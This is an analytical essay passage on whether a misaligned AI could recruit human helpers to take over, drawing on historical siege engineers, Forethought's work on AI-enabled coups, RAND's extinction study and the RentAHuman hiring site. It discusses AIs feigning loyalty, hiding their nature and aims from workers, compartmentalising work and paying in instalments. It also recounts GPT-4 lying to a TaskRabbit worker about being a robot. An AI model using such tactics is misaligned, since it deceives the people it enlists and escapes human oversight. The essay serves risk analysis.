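Planning a takeover would require a lot of this weaker kind of ability. Kublai could test his catapult in front of the Five Gates before sending it into battle. An AI could not run a similar test of its predictions about how several governments would react to it, and it might discover that its judgement was poor only after people had noticed what it was doing. It could ask people with political or military experience for advice, but they would be among the most likely to recognise the plan.

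Human experts may not keep this advantage for long. OpenAI researchers cited by The Rundown AI said that people came up with the ideas the researchers had sampled from the work on a recent model, GPT-6 Astra. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent helped produce important insights. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep having better ideas.

### How much physical work robots can do

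Robots are further from replacing people. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that the American company Figure tested its humanoid robots in 30 homes they had not been in before, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. The robots finished the whole task in 56 per cent of trials, compared with 9 per cent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. At a 56 per cent success rate, a robot would complete five such tasks in a row only about one time in eighteen, if success on one task didn't affect the next.

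Robots do much better when the job hardly varies. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a trial at a Chinese electronics manufacturer in which a robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Another robot, which separates pieces of fabric for sewing, succeeds 97 per cent of the time with a single type of product and fabric. Its maker's general manager said humanoid robots could perform individual processes well but were "still unable to run an entire production flow without human involvement". Chinese government bodies want the capacity to deploy about 10,000 robots by the end of 2026.

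Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their lack of intelligence. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful, and manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids. Lee thinks robots' bodies are also a serious problem. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and human bodies last for decades and heal. A robot would not be worth buying if it had to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wore out.

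Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs with specialised machines and pay people to do the rest. The remaining work would be scattered, so an AI that needed something from a mine in Chile would need someone at that mine to do what the machines couldn't. It would need people in thousands of places, most of whom already work for someone else, so winning over a small group of devoted followers in one place would not be enough.

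### Dependence on human upkeep

The Mongols did not depend on their engineers for survival. If Ismail had fallen ill on the road to Xiangyang, the siege might have lasted longer, but Kublai would still have had his army and his empire. A misaligned AI today would depend on people for its existence as well as for its plans. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that people operate the power plants that supply AI's electricity, so an AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably destroy itself too.

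In an essay from early 2026, Cotra describes what it would take to end this dependence. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. At first the AIs would only have to keep the power on and repair the buildings and chips. To keep growing, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

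In the debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI systems. She wants researchers to work out the number properly and track it, because it affects how a takeover might happen. If an AI needed only a few thousand people, or a few hundred, it might get by with willing or coerced helpers. The comparison with siege engineers would then fit much better, at least in numbers.

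Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that AI could do without people altogether within ten years, and possible within five. Lee gives this less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

Part of their disagreement is about tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down. Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might take decades to get the chip factories running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine. Cotra replied that companies would have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, since chip factories can't keep up with demand. A sufficiently intelligent AI might also rediscover it by reading the textbooks and experimenting. Lee's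 example still gives grounds to doubt that an AI would already have all the expertise it needed, since some expertise exists only in the heads of people who do a physical job.

An AI's dependence on tens of millions of people would be less of a weakness than it sounds, because the AI would not have to recruit most of them. They already run power stations and chip factories because their employers pay them to, and they would probably carry on as long as they saw no reason to stop. Their work would give them leverage over a misaligned AI only if enough of them knew about the AI and were prepared to act. Acting could also harm others, since cutting the power to a large data centre would stop whatever else ran there, and shutting down a grid would hurt everyone who relied on it.

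### What extinction requires and takeover may not

RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, published a study in 2025 of whether AI could cause human extinction. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to prove it wrong by looking at nuclear war, disease and climate change. They thought extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. An AI would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

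- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that would create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The third requirement also covers unwitting recruits. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that RAND's list includes the phrase "persuade or deceive humans". RAND also found that an AI would need either human help or robots to act in the physical world.

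Taking over the world would require less of an AI than causing human extinction. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over and keep control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that studies threats to human survival, argued similarly in its reply to RAND that an AI already in control could make people do any remaining work and would have no need to hurry. RAND's fourth requirement would then not apply to takeover. Being useful would not guarantee people's freedom, since an AI could rule people it still needed, as conquerors ruled the farmers and craftsmen they lived off and could not have replaced.

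However, the Observatory's argument applies only once the AI is in control. Before a takeover, the AI's dependence on the people who keep it running would be a weakness, because they would not yet have to obey it.

### Automation and the power to refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if rulers stopped needing people. Even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. This spreads power through society, because anyone who wants to seize control needs many others to cooperate. People's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has often stopped such attempts. Coups are rare in established democracies partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

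Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this check. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed only him. Strikes would be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' jobs. A small group with sole access to very capable AI could also develop weapons secretly, without human workers who might expose the project. The plotters might not need to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for some coups when other forces did not intervene. All of this would require AI that surpasses the best human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. Those robots would have to be far more capable than one that makes the bed in just over half of its attempts.

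Forethought worries mainly about human plotters, such as heads of state, military officers and AI company executives. But its argument about labour applies whoever gives the orders. If robots have replaced soldiers, no soldiers are left to refuse, whether the robots obey a president or pursue their own goals. Forethought adds that a plotter might unknowingly use misaligned AIs that only pretended to be loyal. The coup could then succeed until the AIs took power for themselves.

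A president plotting a coup can order the army to buy robots, and a chief executive plotting one can tell staff to change how they train a model. Their jobs give them legal standing and inside access, which a misaligned AI would have to get from somewhere else. Such a plotter could provide both. He would be an extremely valuable but unwitting recruit, since he would believe that the AI was working for him. Forethought thinks people would be less likely to use an obviously misaligned AI in a coup, so the AI would have to appear loyal until the end.

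Forethought also describes how a chief executive could order one generation of AIs to make the next secretly loyal to him, and so on until secretly loyal systems reached the military. A misaligned AI that did most of a company's research might pass on its own goals in the same way, without any human plotter. In 2025 Forethought considered it very difficult to make a prominent AI system secretly loyal without anyone noticing, partly because the work needed so much human labour. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will be able to notice.

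People would first have to approve and build the automated army. A soldier's refusal would no longer matter once robots had replaced him, but the engineers, officials and legislators who decided whether to deploy them could have refused years earlier. Forethought has several proposals for that period, including that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers would also hinder a single misaligned AI, which might control only part of the force. It would help much less if the suppliers' AIs were all misaligned and worked together, as they do in Karnofsky's scenario.

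## Whether an AI can reward and punish without an army or territory

A master who still needs people has to give them a reason to keep working. A khan or a sultan could offer an engineer money, rank and safety, and could kill him if he ran away. A misaligned AI might be able to send money, but at first it would have no prisons, executioners or guards on the roads.

### How conquerors held their specialists

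Often the first thing a conqueror gave a specialist was his life. The Mongols chose craftsmen for their skill and cared little about their religion, origin or status, so a useful trade could rescue a man whose neighbours were dying or hauling earth under the city walls. The Ottoman Turks made a similar offer to whole garrisons. The Byzantine historian Doukas (1975), in *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks*, describes how a commander serving Sultan Mehmed II cleared the small forts around Constantinople before the siege of 1453. He left the people who surrendered unharmed and beheaded those who resisted. (Doukas lived through these events; 1975 is the date of the English translation.)

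Families made it harder for the engineers to leave. Ala al-Din and Ismail brought theirs to Kublai's capital, where he housed them. This was a reward, but it also meant that Kublai knew where to find an engineer's wife and children. He may never have threatened them, as he had little need to. Some posts also passed from father to son. According to the *Yuan shi*, Abu Bakr took over the position of his father, Ismail, when Ismail died. In 1275 Kublai also set up a permanent unit of Muslim siege specialists. A father whose son would inherit his post had reason to care about his standing at court long after the current campaign ended.

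High rank did not protect against punishment. Balta, Mehmed's naval commander in 1453, was a Bulgarian nobleman's son whom Mehmed's father had enslaved. After a few enemy ships fought their way through to Constantinople, Mehmed had four attendants hold Balta on the ground and struck him a hundred times, by Doukas's count, with a gold-headed rod.

Mehmed's servants feared him even when his enemy held them captive. Shortly before the war, the Byzantine emperor was holding some of them in Constantinople. They begged him to release them before sunset or else behead them, because Mehmed would kill them if they came back late. The emperor let them go.

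Conquerors' captives could still escape. The gunsmith Jörg of Nuremberg was working for a Bosnian duke when the Ottomans captured him in 1460. He escaped to Venice, but only after serving them for twenty years.

### Engineers who could choose

Urban, or Orban, the Hungarian who cast Mehmed's largest cannon for the siege of Constantinople, was not working as a captive. In the popular version, he first offered his services to the Byzantine emperor and went over to Mehmed because the emperor couldn't afford him. Doukas supports most of this, though he never names him. In his account, the emperor authorised a small stipend, but nobody paid it. The cannon-maker grew desperate and went to Mehmed, who gave him food, clothing and generous pay. Doukas thought a quarter of that money would have kept him in Constantinople.

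An article on the website HistoryNet says Urban arrived in Constantinople early in 1452, but Doukas says he came long before that. Doukas was much closer to the events, and a long wait for pay would help explain Urban's desperation. HistoryNet also describes Urban as one of a growing number of "technical mercenaries" who sold their skills around the Balkans, so he could probably have found other employers.

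Mehmed was paying Urban for knowledge as well as labour. When he asked for a cannon that could break Constantinople's walls, Urban said he knew exactly how strong they were. He could build the gun, he said, but could not guarantee to fire it successfully, and Mehmed told him to leave the firing to others. Urban finished the gun in three months, and in a test at Adrianople it threw a stone a mile.

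Mehmed paid and fed Urban while he worked, so Urban did not need to believe that Mehmed would take Constantinople. But once Urban had accepted, he was living where Mehmed could punish him or hold him by force. An AI that hired someone by email could pay that person but could not use force to keep them working.

Mehmed's army brought a German engineer known as Master George to the siege of Rhodes in 1480. The island belonged to the Knights of St John, a Christian military order. *The History of the Turkish War with the Rhodians, Venetians, Egyptians, Persians*, published in London in 1683, gives a detailed account. Its compiler drew on a manuscript by William Caoursin, the knights' chancellor and an eyewitness, and on a Turkish account by Afendy.

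George appeared at the edge of the city moat at dawn and asked the guards to let him in. He told the knights that his conscience would no longer let him use his skill against fellow Christians. The Grand Master, Peter d'Aubusson, praised his zeal but did not trust him. He told the artillery officers to consult George about every gun position, and he ordered six soldiers never to leave George alone. One battery that George set up had no effect. Then the Turks shot arrows over the wall with letters calling George a villain whom nobody should trust. D'Aubusson decided this was a trick to make the defenders trust George more. George confessed that Mehmed had sent him to study the defences, and the knights hanged him in the marketplace.

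George may have been a spy, as the book claims. But the letters also fit a genuine deserter, since the Turks would have been glad to have the knights kill him. A failed battery proves little, and confessions from that siege are hard to trust. The book attributes another suspected agent's confession to either remorse or torture. Whether or not George was a spy, his death shows that defection was dangerous even for an engineer who got safely across the lines, because the side he joined had good reason to suspect him and could punish him too.

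That other agent, an Albanian assigned to murder d'Aubusson, tried to recruit the Grand Master's secretary, Philelpho, who had recently lost d'Aubusson's trust. The Albanian told him that lost trust seldom returns, that powerful people come to hate anyone they suspect, and that he should strike first. He showed Philelpho a letter from the pasha commanding the Ottoman army and promised him whatever he might want. Philelpho pretended to agree, learned the plan and reported it. He got his position back, and the Albanian and an accomplice were soon dead.

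The pasha had an army of perhaps 100,000 men outside Rhodes, but it could not protect his agents or punish Philelpho inside the walls. D'Aubusson could reward and punish people there. He paid an English sailor 200 gold crowns for untying an anchor that the Turks needed for a floating bridge, and he hanged two soldiers who planned to desert. An AI that approached someone today would be in the Albanian's position, making offers where other people controlled the rewards and punishments. Philelpho may simply have been loyal, as the book presents him, but he also had plenty to gain by staying loyal.

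### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that a witting recruit thinks only of himself and has to decide whether to stay in his master's service or report him. Let

- *w* be his wage now;
- *s* be the chance that the master wins;
- *k* be the chance that the master keeps his promise after winning;
- *B* be the promised reward;
- *R* be what the recruit gains by reporting;
- *d* be the chance that the master punishes him for it;
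- *P* be the cost of that punishment.

He stays if

*w* + *s·k·B* > *R* − *d·P*.

The left side is his wage plus the promised reward, discounted for the chance that he never gets it. The right side is the reward for reporting minus the punishment he can expect. The numbers below are only illustrations, since nobody has measured these quantities.

| | Conqueror | Early AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
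| Wage now (*w*) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance the master wins (*s*) | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Chance it keeps its promise (*k*) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Promised reward (*B*) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from reporting (*R*) | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance of punishment (*d*) | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Cost of punishment (*P*) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of staying | 7.4 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| Value of reporting | −4 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Choice | Stays | Reports | Stays |

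The early AI pays its recruit twice the wage the conqueror pays and promises twice the reward, but the recruit still reports it. He expects the AI to lose and doubts it would pay him even if it won, so a promise of 20 is worth only 0.3 to him. To keep him loyal with promises alone, the AI would have to offer about 167, which he would probably find even harder to believe.

The stronger AI pays and promises the same as the early one. Its recruit stays because he now thinks it will probably win and might well punish him. If *s* and *d* rise steadily together between the two cases, he changes his mind when *s* is about 0.2 and *d* is about 0.18, while he still thinks the odds are four to one against the AI. An AI's lack of a khan's enforcement power would therefore protect people most at the beginning, and could stop protecting them well before the AI was likely to win.

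Trust matters little in these three cases. Even if *k* were zero, the conqueror's engineer and the stronger AI's recruit would stay out of fear. Even if *k* were 1, the early AI's recruit would still report the AI. Trust is decisive when an AI looks capable of winning but can't yet reach people who betray it. With *s* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, for example, the recruit stays only if he thinks the chance that the AI will keep its word is more than one in five.

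The values of *s* and *d* are the recruit's beliefs, which may be wrong. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that AIs and people would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win a conflict. Scores on AI tests don't translate into odds of victory, and there is no past war between humans and AIs to learn from. Both sides would also have reasons to bluff. Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident and assume that an AI could never beat them. A recruit who thought that way would report even a strong AI, while a frightened one might obey an AI that couldn't hurt him.

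An early AI's threats are also weaker because a human helper who reported it could get it destroyed before it took revenge, whereas a deserter would have left Kublai's army intact. Copies of the AI might survive elsewhere, though, and Shulman told Patel that AIs might care little about losing individual copies as long as others could carry on. He also distinguished between negotiating with a power that can destroy your country and dealing with a rogue citizen or an employee. An early AI would be much closer to the rogue citizen.

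The formula leaves out how the authorities might punish a recruit who stays. If he has a one-in-five chance of going to prison, and prison counts as a loss of 10, the value of staying with the early AI falls from 2.3 to 0.3. Governments can also make reporting more attractive. Suppose they protect the stronger AI's recruit so well that *d* falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Reporting is then worth 4, which is still less than the 5.6 he gets from staying, so they would also have to raise the reward for reporting from 5 to more than 6.6.

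A takeover would also harm the recruit. If his work made no difference to whether the AI won, this harm would not affect a purely selfish choice, because he would suffer it whether he stayed or reported. But suppose that the harm to him is 100, and that staying instead of reporting makes a takeover ten percentage points more likely. Staying with the stronger AI is then worth 10 less, so its value falls from 5.6 to −4.4, and he reports. An AI would therefore find it hardest to keep the people whose work mattered most to its success, provided that they understood how much it mattered. Ismail did not face this risk at Xiangyang, since the fall of a Song city was unlikely to harm him. Conscience or devotion could also change the result in either direction.

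### Why a recruit might not believe the promise

Political scientists call it a "commitment problem" when two sides would both benefit from a deal but at least one can't trust the other to keep it. Goldstein's analysis builds on a 1995 paper on the causes of war by the political scientist James Fearon. If two countries dispute something worth 1, and each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of it, each can expect 0.4 from fighting. Both would therefore be better off with any peaceful split that gave each more than 0.4.

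They might still fight if they disagreed about the odds. If each thought it had a 70 per cent chance of winning, each would expect 0.56 from war, and no split could give both of them that much. They might also fight if the odds were about to change. A country that is growing stronger can accept a fair deal today and demand a better one once it is likely to win. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight now. Goldstein thinks people would have the same trouble trusting a deal with AIs whose abilities were growing quickly.

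A recruit's own work could cause the shift in power. Fearon's example was the Golan Heights, which are very hard to bargain over because the high ground gives a military advantage to whoever controls it. Someone who helped an AI secure its own servers would give it a similar advantage. Once he had done the work, the AI would need him less, and he would have less power to insist on his reward.

The danger is smaller if power shifts slowly. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argued that opponents may be able to keep bargaining when change is gradual. A recruit could then ask for more as the AI grew more powerful, and stop work if it refused. But Goldstein expects AI's abilities to improve partly in sudden jumps. After one, a recruit might discover that the AI no longer needed him.

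Conquerors broke promises too. During the siege of Rhodes, the pasha's envoy urged the knights to surrender on good terms. As Caoursin and Afendy recount, the knights answered that Mehmed seldom kept his word, and that he had killed David Comnenus, the last emperor of Trebizond, and all his children despite a public promise. Mehmed had no further use for a deposed emperor, but he kept attacking cities and needed people who could break walls. If he had cheated Urban, other gun founders might have heard about it and gone elsewhere. He still had a foreign siege engineer in his service at Rhodes, 27 years after Constantinople. The engineers' best guarantee was probably that he would need engineers for his next siege. An AI that expected robots to do its work after a takeover would not have this reason to keep its promises to the humans who had helped it.

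The Genoese merchants of Galata, across the harbour from Constantinople, had a weaker guarantee. According to Doukas, they supplied Mehmed's camp openly, while some of them slipped into Constantinople at night and fought beside the defenders the next day. They also warned the Turks of a plan to burn Mehmed's ships, and more than 150 of the men sent to burn them drowned. The next day, Turkish gunners sank a Galata merchant ship. When its owners complained, Mehmed's ministers said they had mistaken it for an enemy vessel and promised compensation once the city fell. Galata surrendered and kept much of its trade but lost its independence, so Doukas overstates its losses when he writes that it soon suffered the same fate as Constantinople.

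In their interview, Shulman and Patel gave two more examples of supporters who lost their influence after a victory. Shulman pointed out that the Spanish gradually subjugated the local peoples who had helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs. Patel cited Lyndon Johnson, who spent decades convincing conservative Southern politicians that he was on their side. They helped him rise, but as president he became a major force for liberal reform.

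The economist Roger Myerson argued in 2008 that a leader whom nobody can check has trouble recruiting supporters, because they expect him to cheat them after he wins. He can recruit them more easily by giving them a court or council, where they would find out if he cheated one of them and could turn against him together.

Something similar may have happened at Rhodes without a council. According to the London book, the pasha promised his soldiers the plunder of the city before the final assault. Afendy wrote that as they were about to enter it, the pasha announced that the treasure belonged to the sultan, and the soldiers lost their enthusiasm and the assault collapsed. The book rejects Afendy's account because Ottoman commanders normally let their troops plunder a city they had stormed. If Afendy was right, though, the soldiers could punish the pasha because he still needed them and they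 had all heard the same announcement.

An AI's recruits would find it much harder to act together than captured siege engineers did. If the AI compartmentalised its work to avoid exposure, they might never meet. This secrecy would also make the AI's promises less credible, because none of them would hear about it if the AI cheated another.

Shulman nevertheless thought an AI's promise of good treatment was "not totally unbelievable", because keeping it would take very little of the AI's resources. A reward that seemed enormous to one person would be tiny to an AI that controlled the world. But the AI would also have to care at least slightly about the recruit, or have some use for a reputation as an honest partner. Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because he thinks bargaining models don't apply to people who step on anthills. After a takeover, an AI's relationship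 with its former recruits might be closer to that of a person with an anthill.

### Paying before the work is finished

Shulman's answer to distrust was to give people something valuable immediately. In the early-AI example, a wage above 4.5 would keep the recruit in service even if he thought the promise was worthless. Urban accepted a similar bargain. The commitment problem is therefore a much weaker obstacle for an AI with plenty of money than for one that can offer only a share of its future victory.

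But if the AI paid the recruit everything in advance, he could keep the money and report the AI anyway. His only remaining incentive to stay would be a promise worth 0.3, against 4.5 for reporting. Mehmed could safely pay Urban generously before the cannon existed because Urban was living under his rule.

The AI could reduce the risk by paying in instalments, each one after a small piece of work. Freelancers often work this way for clients they never meet, because neither side has to risk much at a time. A recruit who reported the AI would lose the payments he still expected. This would deter him most near the start of a long job. Near the end, he would have little left to earn and could go to the police after collecting the last payment.

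A recruit who had knowingly helped a misaligned AI for months might be afraid to report it, because he could face prison. Each task he completed might make reporting less attractive. His fear of his own government would give the AI some of a conqueror's hold over him without any soldiers. The government could loosen that hold by promising leniency to recruits who came forward, and its promise would be easier to believe than one from the AI, because it would have courts and a public record to support it.

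All these calculations assume the recruit knows who he is working for. If he doesn't, *R* is close to zero and an ordinary wage is enough to keep him.

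## Whether recruits know whom they are working for

Ismail could see whom he was serving. He worked among Kublai's soldiers, within sight of the walls he had to break. According to the *Yuan shi*, he studied the ground at Xiangyang before placing his machine at the city's south-east corner. Someone who takes a job through a website today may see only a few lines of text, a price and a deadline.

A person working for a misaligned AI might not know that his employer is an AI, what the AI is trying to achieve, or how his task contributes to that goal. He can know one of these things without knowing the others. An electrician wiring a data centre knows what he is building, but might wrongly believe that people run the company that ordered it. Someone who knowingly takes orders from an AI manager might be wrong about its goals.

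Whether a worker would object depends mostly on what he knows about the AI's aim. Many people would happily run an errand for an AI, but few would help one take over the world. Still, a worker who learned that his client was an AI might ask about its aim, so a misaligned AI could have reason to hide both its aim and the fact that it is an AI.

A misaligned AI might be able to hide from its recruits behind an existing company. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer, describes a thought experiment that the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen published in 1986. A company gradually replaces its workers with machines, lets computers make its decisions and buys back its own shares, until it has no human staff or owners. Dan-Cohen thought outsiders would hardly notice. If an AI secretly took over only the decisions, the staff would still know the company's name,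 address and products, but would be wrong about who was in charge.

### What workers can see on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, the hiring website that The Decoder described, opened in February 2026. AI agents can search people's profiles, post tasks and pay for the work. The site now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. The first detailed study of it was *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), who downloaded all 303 publicly visible tasks on 20 February.

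The researchers used the site's account numbers to work out how each task had arrived. The ordinary web page accounted for 204 tasks, access keys (which let a program use the site directly) for 52, and a connection designed for AI agents for 47. The researchers call the last two "programmatic channels", and together they accounted for 99 tasks, or 32.7 per cent.

Workers had no reliable way to tell these tasks from the rest. The site recorded each employer's type, but the entry was "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 from the programmatic channels. Display names didn't help much either. One account posted 20 tasks under three names, typically about half a minute apart.

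The median pay was $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of around a million dollars. Mehta and Deshkumar put total applications at 50,953, but one of their tables gives 29,953. The lower figure matches the sum of the table's entries for the three channels, so it may be correct. Either way, many people applied to an employer they couldn't identify.

Far fewer people got work. The 303 tasks offered 12,049 places in total, because some needed hundreds of people to do the same thing. The study is also inconsistent about how many places were filled. One passage seems to count 295, or 2.4 per cent, while a table gives 0.8 per cent. One of the researchers applied for a trivial task and did it, but never heard back or received any money. The study is therefore better evidence about who will apply for an anonymous job than about who will finish one. It also covers only the tasks visible on one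 day, when the site was about two weeks old and getting a lot of press attention.

A programmatic channel doesn't prove that an AI was acting on its own, because a person can use an access key or tell an agent exactly what to post. In one of the study's examples, an agent posted a request, "with no apparent human review", for someone to bring a cold drink to a man in Barcelona at an exact time. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on criminal law, quotes more of what is clearly the same listing, in which the agent explains that "my human David" needs someone to meet him with a Pepsi. David was probably the agent's user, and may well have asked for the drink himself. Conversely, a program that controls a web browser would look like an ordinary human user.

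Later evidence suggests that most of the tasks still come from people. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Of these, 676 were labelled as posted by humans, 72 as posted by agents or bots, and 31 as "other". Nobody had verified the labels, so the 9 per cent attributed to agents is no more certain than the earlier 33 per cent, and the two figures measure different things. But Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, an article for the newspaper El País, reported that the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, also said most listings come from humans who run or use agents.

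Pérez Colomé describes a worker who stood in a Budapest square for two hours, for $70, with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. But a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, had thought up the job and offered the money. Anyone who believed the sign would have mistaken a human employer for an AI. A misaligned AI would want people to make the opposite mistake and think they were working for a human.

Many workers also didn't know what their work was for. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing gave no reason. Mehta and Deshkumar found a series of tasks in which workers phoned a public library, asked about its opening hours and sent the answer to a piece of software. The calls may have been for something as harmless as an online directory, but the callers couldn't check.

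Some of the tasks looked abusive. Two people classified them separately and agreed closely, and the problems they found included fraud, impersonation and gathering information about people and places. The categories contain 35 tasks, but the paper later gives the total as 51, so between 12 and 17 per cent of all the tasks looked abusive. Some of the most openly dubious tasks attracted dozens of applicants. Someone who overlooks signs of fraud wouldn't necessarily help with a takeover, but might not ask the questions that would uncover one.

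Employers often learned much more about the workers than the workers learned about them. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of the tasks required some proof of the worker's identity. Kublai and Ismail each knew who the other was, but an AI could know a worker's name and address while the worker knew nothing about the AI.

### The GPT-4 test on TaskRabbit

The best-known example of an AI hiding what it was from a worker is a test of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested whether the model could gather resources and copy itself without help. In the popular version, GPT-4 decided to hire a person through the errand website TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, and lied when the worker asked if it was a robot.

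OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the lie but describes its examples as "cherry picked" and "not zero-shot", meaning that OpenAI chose them to illustrate particular concerns and that the model did not produce them from a bare request. The report also includes the testers' conclusion that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own.

The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help the model had. The researchers told it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit login, a false name, a phone number and a debit card with $250 on it. The model had no web browser, so a researcher clicked and typed for it and described the results.

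GPT-4 wrote the job description, offered $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account within minutes. When the model tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and proposed handing it to a copy of itself. A researcher deleted that idea and wrote in a hint that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model then asked him for help, and he solved one, but the website showed a second. When the model went back to him, he asked, with a laughing emoji, whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, so it told him it had a vision impairment. It sent him the second CAPTCHA, and he replied with the answer. GPT-4 gave him five stars and a 10 per cent tip, but the CAPTCHA had expired by the time it submitted his answer.

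So people chose the goal, the website and the idea of hiring someone. The model wrote the lie, although the researchers had given it a false identity. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which revisits the episode, acknowledges the "heavy human scaffolding" but still treats the lie as proof that GPT-4 was competent at social manipulation. One excuse to one worker who had no particular reason to care is weak evidence for that.

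Nobody had told him anything about AI. He became suspicious and asked his question because the client couldn't do something that almost any person can do. A client's odd requests can reveal that it is an AI even if its messages read like a person's, but here a one-sentence lie was enough to reassure him.

AI agents now need much less help to hire people. Fortune (2026) reported in June that an agent managing a café for the company Andon Labs had by itself advertised for a barista, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers.

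### Who is responsible if the worker didn't know

An AI has no legal identity, so JURIST asks whether the other party to the worker's contract is the agent's developer, the hiring website or whichever company holds the account. Andon Labs avoids the problem at its San Francisco shop, where an agent hired two people but the company is their formal employer. If a misaligned AI had escaped its developers' control, no person or company would have agreed to be its recruits' formal employer.

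The question is harder if the work turns out to be criminal. Krook discusses it mainly under UK law, where a worker's guilt usually depends on what he knew. He cites an old English case in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife, because she hadn't known about the poison. Lawyers call someone in her position an "innocent agent".

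When a human plans a crime, responsibility moves up from the worker to the planner, but when an AI plans it, there may be nobody above the worker to hold responsible. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make lots of money and later discovers that it has hired people to run an illegal pyramid scheme. The user didn't intend the crime, the developer didn't foresee it and prosecutors can't charge the AI, so nobody is guilty if the workers knew nothing about it either.

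Krook works through five such scenarios, each with a user, an AI, a developer and a worker, which gives 20 verdicts. Only one verdict is clear liability, for a user who deliberately sets out to commit a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected. In the other nine, five of which concern the AI itself, the party escapes liability. If the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, and Krook thinks they would have a strong incentive to find a way to hold him responsible.

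Avoiding the truth doesn't always protect a worker from liability. Krook notes that "wilful ignorance", such as suspecting a crime and deliberately not asking about it, may count as a guilty state of mind. He also suggests that courts could come to expect workers to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents, particularly once the dangers are widely known. That would give workers a reason to question strange jobs.

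Krook goes further and proposes strict liability for workers where the risks are common knowledge, so that a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove intent. This could discourage unwitting recruits from reporting a misaligned AI. A witting recruit may be afraid to report one because he would be confessing to a crime. Under the present rule, an unwitting recruit who discovers the truth has much less to fear, but under strict liability he could already be guilty when he finds out.

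### Oak Ridge

Human employers have sometimes kept large workforces from knowing what they were making. During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Oak Ridge was a secret town that grew to about 75,000 people. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted everyone to know only what their job required.

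In one of the plants, young women, many of them just out of high school, sat at control panels and turned knobs to keep the needles on the dials where they should be. They were separating out the kind of uranium that a bomb needs. Most of them learned this only in August 1945, after the United States had destroyed Hiroshima.

Their ignorance doesn't seem to have made them worse at the job. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer who supervised the plants, later described a contest in which they produced more than the scientists who had developed the machines. He thought the scientists lost time because they couldn't resist investigating every small movement of a dial.

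Oak Ridge is good evidence for the bypass view's claim that an employer can get important work from people who don't know what it is for. But the operators knew much more than a worker on RentAHuman does. They knew that they worked for their own government and that the work was meant to help win a war most of them supported. They accepted not knowing what their own part contributed largely because they trusted their employer, and an anonymous client would not start with that trust.

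The secrecy at Oak Ridge also depended on enforcement. The site had fences, guards and identity badges, and people who talked too much could lose their jobs. A misaligned AI without territory could withhold information from its workers, but it couldn't stop them from talking to each other after work. It would have to rely on their never meeting, or on their knowing too little to learn much from each other.

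### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

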